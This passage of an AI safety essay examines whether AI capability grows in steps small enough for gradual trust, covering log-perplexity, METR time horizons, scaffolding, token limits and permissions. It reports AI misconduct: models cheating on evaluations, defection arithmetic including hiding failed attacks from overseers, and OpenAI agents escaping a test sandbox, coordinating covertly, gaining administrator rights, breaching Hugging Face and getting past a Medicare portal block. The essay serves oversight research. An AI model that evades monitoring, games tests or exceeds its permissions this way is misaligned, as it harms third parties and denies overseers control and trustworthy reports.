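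The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. A small sample matters more if later models were trained on similar text.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. If the new one cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. For example, a model that averages 0.90 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens has a total score of 900. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 900 tokens averages 1.00 per token and looks worse. If uncorrected, such a change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again,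 so it casts more doubt on the flat stretch than on the steep one.

Different tokenizers also make it hard to compare models from different companies. Microsoft made such a comparison by using OpenAI's tokenizer and test text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers don't have that text, and they train on different mixtures of data. Pachocki admits these difficulties and says log-perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

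Pachocki names two further weaknesses of log-perplexity as a measure of step size. It does not capture gains from outside pretraining, including the large gain from letting a model reason at length before it answers. Its minimum is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum.

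If the log-perplexity floor were at 0.60, GPT-4 would have closed about 21% of the distance that remained after GPT-3.5. A move from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of what remains now, although it is a slightly smaller fall in log-perplexity. With a floor at 0.30, the two figures would be 12% and 15%. The same fall could therefore be a moderate step or a very large one, depending on where the floor is, which nobody has measured.

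### From steady skill to sudden success

Small improvements per token compound over a long text. If a new model's log-perplexity is 0.08 lower than the old one's, it assigns a typical 100-token passage about 3,000 times the probability. Small improvements per step compound similarly in long tasks where any mistake ruins the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability $s$, and mistakes are independent, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $s^n$.

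| Success at each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 97% | 74% | 4.8% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each row adds one percentage point of skill per step. Success at the short task rises gradually, while success at the long task stays close to zero for the first few rows and then jumps by 24 percentage points with the last point of skill. Someone who watched only the long task would see one model that couldn't do it, followed by a model that often could.

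Suppose the 100-step task is a betrayal, and the survivable range again runs from a 20% chance of success to 50%. The AI reaches 20% when its success rate per step is about 98.4%, and 50% at about 99.3%, so the range is only 0.9 percentage points wide. A model with a 98% success rate per step would behave well because its betrayal would have only a 13% chance of succeeding. If its successor's rate is 99.5%, the successor's first attempt has a 61% chance of succeeding. For a betrayal of 1,000 steps, the range is about a tenth as wide.

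On real tasks, an AI can notice a mistake and fix it, which can make the rise in success even more abrupt. If a model that gets 98% of steps right learns to catch and fix nine tenths of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 13% to 82%.

A model's mistakes are not really independent either. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lacks one skill a task requires may fail every attempt, and its successor may succeed nearly every time.

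### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before any model solved open problems. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted continued failure.

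Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only if every character was right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement was gradual instead of sudden.

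This is the same arithmetic as in the table, and it means forecasters may be able to predict an ability before it appears if they score the parts of a task separately. The jump in power is still real, because a computer attack that is nearly right usually does nothing, and a finished proof is worth far more than a mostly finished one. The all-or-nothing score is often closer to what people care about, particularly on tasks they hope an AI will fail.

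Researchers can also use partial credit to foresee an ability only if they have thought to test for it. They knew they wanted arithmetic, so they could go back and score it digit by digit. Nobody can do that for the unknown abilities that Pachocki expects between 0.68 and 0.70.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measurements come closer to a model's practical power than log-perplexity does. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success to the time people took. An agent's time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

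Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's figures for some well-known models.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4 |

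The table skips many models, so the real steps were often smaller. GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six hours. Its horizon was still about 90 times as long as GPT-4's, although the two models had almost the same log-perplexity. Overseers who relied on log-perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that increase.

The trend has also become steeper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. With the revised test, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

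METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reported that the update includes far longer tasks than the original and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

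Performance in ordinary work lags too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate both what AI can do on the job and how fast it is improving.

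Naam is probably right about the level of ability. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their tasks, even though these are much shorter than the tasks that earlier models could do half the time in METR's test. He is less convincing when he says progress is slow, because success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months. Benchmarks probably exaggerate an AI's chances at the messy work a betrayal might involve, such as winning over officials or running a company in secret. Breaking into a computer is much more like a benchmark task, because the AI can check at once whether it has worked.

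### The case of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. METR put an early version's time horizon at about 16 hours, and it considers its measurements beyond that point unreliable. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead estimated the jump from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Converted into time horizons, the jump was about 2.9 doublings, which would raise the time horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

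An estimate of 16 hours would make Mythos a modest step beyond Opus 4.6, while 87 hours would make it a sevenfold step. The higher figure is a rough guess because it depends on a conversion between two scales and on the very uncertain estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. However, Mythos completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, which is some direct evidence for a large step.

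The gap was clearest in computer security. Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

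Anthropic held back general release for this reason. It gave access to a limited group of companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic could restrict access to offset the jump in capability because it had found the jump before release, in an area where it had suitable tests.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the alarm over Mythos was excessive. He objects that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time and covers only software. He adds that tools such as code interpreters probably account for much of the recent gains, and that Mythos was not far above the existing trend on Epoch's index.

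A 50% success rate is far too low for an employer who wants dependable work, but it is quite high for a security team facing an AI that can try a break-in repeatedly, since an attacker who succeeds half the time will probably get in within two attempts. Marcus's point about the trend isn't very reassuring either, because a jump can be on trend and still skip levels of capability. Gradual trust depends on the size of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, which was very large in attacks on Firefox.

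### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, which gave them a rare look at the models between public releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

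The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. The estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

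METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of it. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. It also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

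Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the existence of redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for part of the estimate of about two. The figure of 1.9 from the index is easier to assess, but its wide range makes it weak evidence for a precise doubling.

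The unreleased internal models also bear on whether Mythos was a single jump or the start of faster progress. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they rule out one jump at Mythos with no other change in speed, though someone looking only at public models could see that pattern. Anthropic finished training three of these internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

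A few data points aren't enough to tell whether AI power jumped once or began growing faster, and the two call for different precautions. A single jump is a problem only when the developer has to decide what the new model may do. Faster growth enlarges every later step unless the developer makes decisions more often. METR's trend line now rises by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. For a company that reviews its models' power every three months, that raises each step from about 4 points to about 7. To get back to 4, it would have to review them about every seven weeks.

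Anthropic may be able to observe smaller steps between models internally. In two cases, dprkay inferred from matching dates that an internal model was another version of a public one, and found that the two versions differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. The public sees fewer models and larger steps. If a company releases only every third model, its staff may observe the intermediate behavior that gradual trust depends on, while customers and regulators go straight from the first model to the fourth.

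### Jumps in past technologies

Large jumps have happened in the history of technology, but they are uncommon. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, examined 37 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. The group chose many of these trends because someone had suggested a jump there, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often jumps occur in technology generally.

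The size of a jump can depend heavily on how it is measured. AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons amounted to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but it found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Someone tracking only energy per dollar would have seen nothing remarkable in 1945, even though a single aircraft could then destroy a city. Log-perplexity could be a similarly poor guide to an AI's power.

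By Grace's method, Mythos is a very small jump. It represents eight months of progress in two, a jump of about six months, which is far short of a century. But a jump's size in years is a poor measure of the change in power unless the field's previous rate of progress is also known. When time horizons grow tenfold a year, a six-month jump more than triples them, whereas a field that improves by 1% a year would need over a century to improve as much.

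### Knowing the size of a step in advance

Developers can predict some aspects of a model's performance before training it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's score at predicting the company's own code, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts assume that the training method stays the same. METR's finding about Anthropic calls that assumption into question, because the recent acceleration came from something other than faster growth in computing power. Developers also can't determine what a model will be able to do from an accurate forecast of this score.

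Developers can test a model once it exists, but the best tests are running out of difficult tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.2's estimate was six hours, so Opus 4.6's time horizon could have been slightly shorter or eleven times as long. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could do research independently were already too easy for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace junior researchers.

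Models can also distort a measurement by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result of the evaluation depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. Such evaluations also usually take at least a week or two, a significant delay if a company finishes a new model every month or two.

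Even the developer may be unsure of a step's size after taking it. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document said the company had plausibly passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

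All these figures measure capability, but the survivable range depends on the chance that a betrayal would succeed, which is harder to measure. A developer that wants to be sure of taking small steps should plan for the top of its range of estimates. For Opus 4.6, that would have meant assuming the model was eleven times as capable as GPT-5.2 on long software tasks, and limiting its access accordingly until better tests narrowed the range.

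## Jumps from tools, scaffolding and further training

Even a perfect test on release day would measure a model only with that day's software, tools, running time and permissions. People can later train the model further, have it reason for longer before it answers, or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan, use tools and remember. They can also run more copies of it or give it new tools, more time or wider permissions. Each of these changes can make a trusted AI more powerful without a new base model (the model that pretraining produces).

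### A common unit for different improvements

These improvements help with different tasks, so their sizes are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing $C$ and then improve it in some other way. Let $C'$ be the amount of training computing that an unimproved model would need to get the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

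$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing the training computing more than 20 times. On other factual questions it was equivalent to an increase of more than 7 times, and on translation there was little or no gain, even though one of the tools was a translator. The extra training took about 0.1% of the computing used to train the original model.

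Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5 on at least one test, and some had gains above 20. They took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A high figure can also mean that extra computing in training barely helps on that test. The unit doesn't work when an improvement makes a new kind of task possible, because a model that can't open a web browser won't learn to open one however much computing goes into its training.

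The figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the low cost still matters. In 2023, far more people could afford to improve a leading model than the few companies that could afford to train one.

### Reasoning and further training

OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

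Using two Claude models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking at answer time. Since gains multiply, each contributes roughly a factor of three. Changing a setting so that a trained model thinks for longer might therefore improve it as much as tripling its training compute would. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the tests it examined, and expects the largest gains where answers are easy to check.

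Further training can also produce gains that better scaffolding can't. *SIA* (2026) describes an automatic system that improved gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights (the numbers that training produces). On LawBench, a set of legal problems, the model scored 13.5% with its initial scaffolding, 50.0% with better scaffolding, and 70.1% when the system also changed its weights. In writing fast code for one mathematical operation, better scaffolding made little difference, but adding further training made the code about 12 times as fast. Someone who tried only new scaffolding would have concluded that the model had little room to improve at this task.

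### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 nearly tie on OpenAI's log-perplexity curve, which suggests how much these methods can add when combined. Mowshowitz concludes on thezvi that, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining.

Pachocki's original post for OpenAI supports this, though less directly, because its text doesn't give a number for GPT-5.2 and the comparison relies on reading a point off a graph. But Pachocki's warning that log-perplexity misses the gains from reasoning fits Mowshowitz's conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

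Progress on other measures sped up during this flat stretch. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models' scores on its index of general ability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed an "invisible capability line" in coding through only incremental improvements.

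Most of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 therefore probably came after pretraining. But GPT-5.2 has a different base model, which may be better in ways that a test on OpenAI's code doesn't measure, and the change of tokenizer may hide some progress. The comparison also can't show that today's methods would turn the original GPT-4 into something like GPT-5.2.

### Scaffolding and tools

Measurements of scaffolding's effect differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses another common name for scaffolding, collects cases where only the scaffolding around a model changed. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) compares leaderboard entries for command-line tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *SWE-Bench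 Pro V2* (2026) makes a similar comparison on programming tasks.

| Source | Model | Gap between two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | GPT-5 | 34 points (12% and 46%) |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 points |
| Vaughan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 points (58% and 82%) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Inkling | 7.5 points |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Kimi K3 | 1.7 points |

The large gaps should be discounted somewhat. GPT-5 scored 12% in an all-purpose scaffold and 46% in one made for programming, so the gap is partly due to using a scaffold poorly suited to the tasks. Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One of Starace's scaffolds also had different web tools from the others. The leaderboard gap is harder to dismiss, because the lower score came from Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, and the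 higher one from an outside tool called ForgeCode. But competitors on a leaderboard have a strong incentive to tune their software to its tasks.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a much less dramatic result. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, beat METR's usual scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. METR notes that companies build these products for people who check in on the agent's work, while METR's own tests run without anyone there.

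*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded. This doesn't mean scaffolds hardly matter, since the choice of model, which clearly does matter, explained only 2.7%. Most of the explained variation came from some tasks being much harder than others.

These results fit together if most of the benefit of scaffolding comes from giving a model a suitable loop and the right tools, and elaborate features add little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, likewise finds that complexity is a poor guide to how well scaffolding works. The jump to worry about is then from the performance measured in a careless test to the performance a competent user can get. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5 only in the wrong scaffold would have missed nearly three quarters of the successes that a user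 with the right one could get.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models need scaffolding less. In *HarnessX* (2026), Opus 4.6 automatically rewrote other models' scaffolding, which raised success rates in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by 14.5 points on average. Weaker models gained more. Starace predicted the same pattern but found that Anthropic's strongest model gained the most on the harder questions. Perhaps scaffolding both makes up for weaknesses that better models don't have and allows longer work that only better models can do.

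A new model can make an old one more powerful. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AIs wrote scaffolding for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and with the best version it beat the plain, larger GPT-5.4 on every test. Some of this ability came from the stronger AI, which had turned the reasoning into an ordinary program, and the gains were smaller where that was difficult. But a company that had approved GPT-5.4-mini for sensitive work and then added this scaffolding would still have a more capable system than the one it approved, because a different model had improved.

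Tools can give an AI new ways to act as well as more skill. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction to make ibuprofen, the system could search the web, work out a procedure and write code to control a liquid-handling robot. GPT-4 already knew some chemistry, but without the robot it could only give someone instructions.

### Running longer and running more copies

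Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that limit and reported large effects in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On its computer security tasks, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. (AISI's horizons require success 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%.)

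A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated from tests with the lower limit that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so raising the limit for the same models added as much as 13 months of progress.

Agents need more tokens for longer jobs. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's exercises is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have made every model look incapable of it.

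A developer can use the same token limit as a safeguard. If the limit in ordinary use leaves an agent too few tokens to finish a long attack, tests with that limit are realistic. But if the developer tests with 2.5 million tokens and its customers pay for 50 million, the tests can underestimate what the agent can do.

Extra running time also has limits. On a set of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token limit, and AISI expects extra time to help little where an agent can't check its work. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that gains eventually level off in every period studied. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a 90% cut in a model's training computing took about 25 times as much computing at run time, though the token counts given for one science test work out to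 about 14 times. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord recalls that an early version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a ten-year-old can do in minutes.

High cost is a weak protection, though, because prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index drops about 73-fold a year. Much of that drop comes from newer, more efficient models, so an old model doesn't become cheaper nearly as fast. The level at which extra tokens stop helping has also generally risen, and AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

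Extra computing can also be used to run more copies in parallel. Davidson and colleagues report a case in which GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 at programming when software had it try many approaches, test them and learn from the failures, using about 80 times as much computing per problem. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that reducing the computing needed to run a model has a similar effect. If AI could do the work of human researchers, a tenfold reduction would be like increasing the workforce from 30 million people to 300 million.

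Running many copies of an AI matters most to gradual trust when overseers can't see the copies' failures. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of devising a working computer attack each time it tries, and it can test the result on a practice machine. If fifty copies each try once, independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one attack works. If the AI then uses only that attack, overseers never see the failures, and the first attempt they could observe is likely to succeed. If every attempt had to happen on the real network, overseers would almost certainly see a failure first.

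### Wider permissions

New permissions can make an AI more likely to succeed at a task without improving its score on any test. Suppose an agent could steal a large sum only by making five improper payments, and the person who approves payments has an independent 30% chance of missing each one. All five would get through about 0.24% of the time. If the firm then lets the agent make payments of that size without approval, all five would go through every time. The firm may see the change as a minor time-saver, but it has removed a safeguard that would almost always have stopped the theft.

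Small changes in permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent can easily leak customer files by email only if it can both read the files and send email. Each permission may look safe to the manager who grants it, even when it is the one that gives the agent both.

### When a judgment about trust expires

A safety test therefore supports a judgment about a model in a particular set-up. Anyone who changes the set-up may be taking a new step, including a customer who doesn't know about the original test.

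Scaffolding changes especially often. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex tool had 518 releases in 293 days, nearly two a day. If a safety evaluation takes a week or two, nobody can repeat it for every release. Most updates probably change little, though. Researchers ran 35 successive releases of a similar tool, Qwen Code, with the same model, and its success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no statistically clear upward trend. The test had only 50 tasks, so some of that variation must be chance. Overseers could reserve full tests for large changes and run quick ones regularly, so that many small gains don't add up unnoticed.

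An AI's habits may carry over between set-ups better than its abilities do. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counted how often models took them. GPT-5.4 took them in 51% of runs in its own scaffolding and 58% in shared scaffolding. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71% and 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If an AI cheats in one set-up, overseers should expect it to cheat in others. Good behavior is less likely to carry over, because a better set-up can raise the chance of success for an AI that is waiting to misbehave.

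Monitoring may not transfer between scaffolds either. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 reached its answers differently in different scaffolds. When some answers could come from either a chart or a program's text output, it relied on the text output of unmodified code in 41% of runs in Claude Code and 21% in another scaffold. Overseers who had learned what normal work looks like in one scaffold could raise false alarms or miss real problems in the other.

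A company that runs its own model can at least watch how customers use it, limit its features or withdraw it. Once a company releases the weights, anyone with enough hardware can train the model further, remove limits on its running time and connect it to whatever they like. The decision to release the weights therefore covers every later step. The improvements to gpt-oss-120b are an ordinary example, since OpenAI had no further decision to make about them.

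### Leaving room for later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommended testing a model with the best available improvements and treating the result as a lower bound on its abilities. They also suggested a safety buffer, where developers add protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Some company policies now require this. AISI tests models with several token limits and is trying to find the point at which a higher limit no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

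METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, from late 2025, put that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement. METR assumed no important change in what the model had access to or how OpenAI trained it. Using an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, METR also concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but warned that it couldn't rule out a break.

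Claude Mythos Preview came about five months later, with a horizon of at least roughly 16 hours on METR's estimate. An evaluator would have had to assume a doubling about every two months to leave enough room for a model like that. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which was assessing OpenAI's models and later revised its test. But an evaluator who had relied on the seven-month doubling time METR published in early 2025 would have left far too little room.

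AISI's forecasts for computer security had the same problem. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and later shortened its estimate of the doubling time to about half that. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

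If an evaluator in November 2025 had used the eight-month estimate to leave room for six months of progress, they would have allowed for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.7. On the revised trend, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.4, so the allowance would have been somewhat too small. Raising the token limit had a much larger effect, with no wait.

A company can use a smaller margin if it holds customers to the token limits, tools and permissions it tested, and tests again before relaxing them. If it releases the model's weights, it can't enforce any of those limits, so the margin has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

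## Incidents with AI agents and whether small failures come first

If an AI's power grows in small enough steps, failed or minor defections should appear before any that could win. The incidents of 2026 allow a first test of that prediction, mostly because OpenAI published detailed accounts of its own agents' misconduct. Some of these incidents may not have been defections, since the agents may have had no aim beyond finishing their tasks.

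### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

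The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in what OpenAI thought was a closed environment. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report trace the problem to training runs in May.

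| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One agent couldn't reach files it needed, tried to get onto the internet and failed | No response reported |
| May 12–13 | Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other notes on an internal server | No response reported |
| May 26 | Agents got onto the internet | One team noticed at about this time |
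| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | Staff investigated an alert the next day and let the test continue |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents crashed the server | Staff fixed known weaknesses and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents got back online and started a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents |

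The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), though Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI blames a habit of cheating, a reluctance to give up, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent found a way to copy the program it was supposed to recreate and earned a high reward for submitting the copy.

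METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those 700 already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check for cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

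OpenAI staff thought they were testing separate agents, but a thousand agents ended up with internet access and a way to work together, which nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them. The agents' power jumped during the test because they pooled their discoveries, reaching results that METR thinks none could have reached alone. A developer who plans a small increase in power can therefore get a large one.

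### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. The agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicine. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block.

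The direct harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

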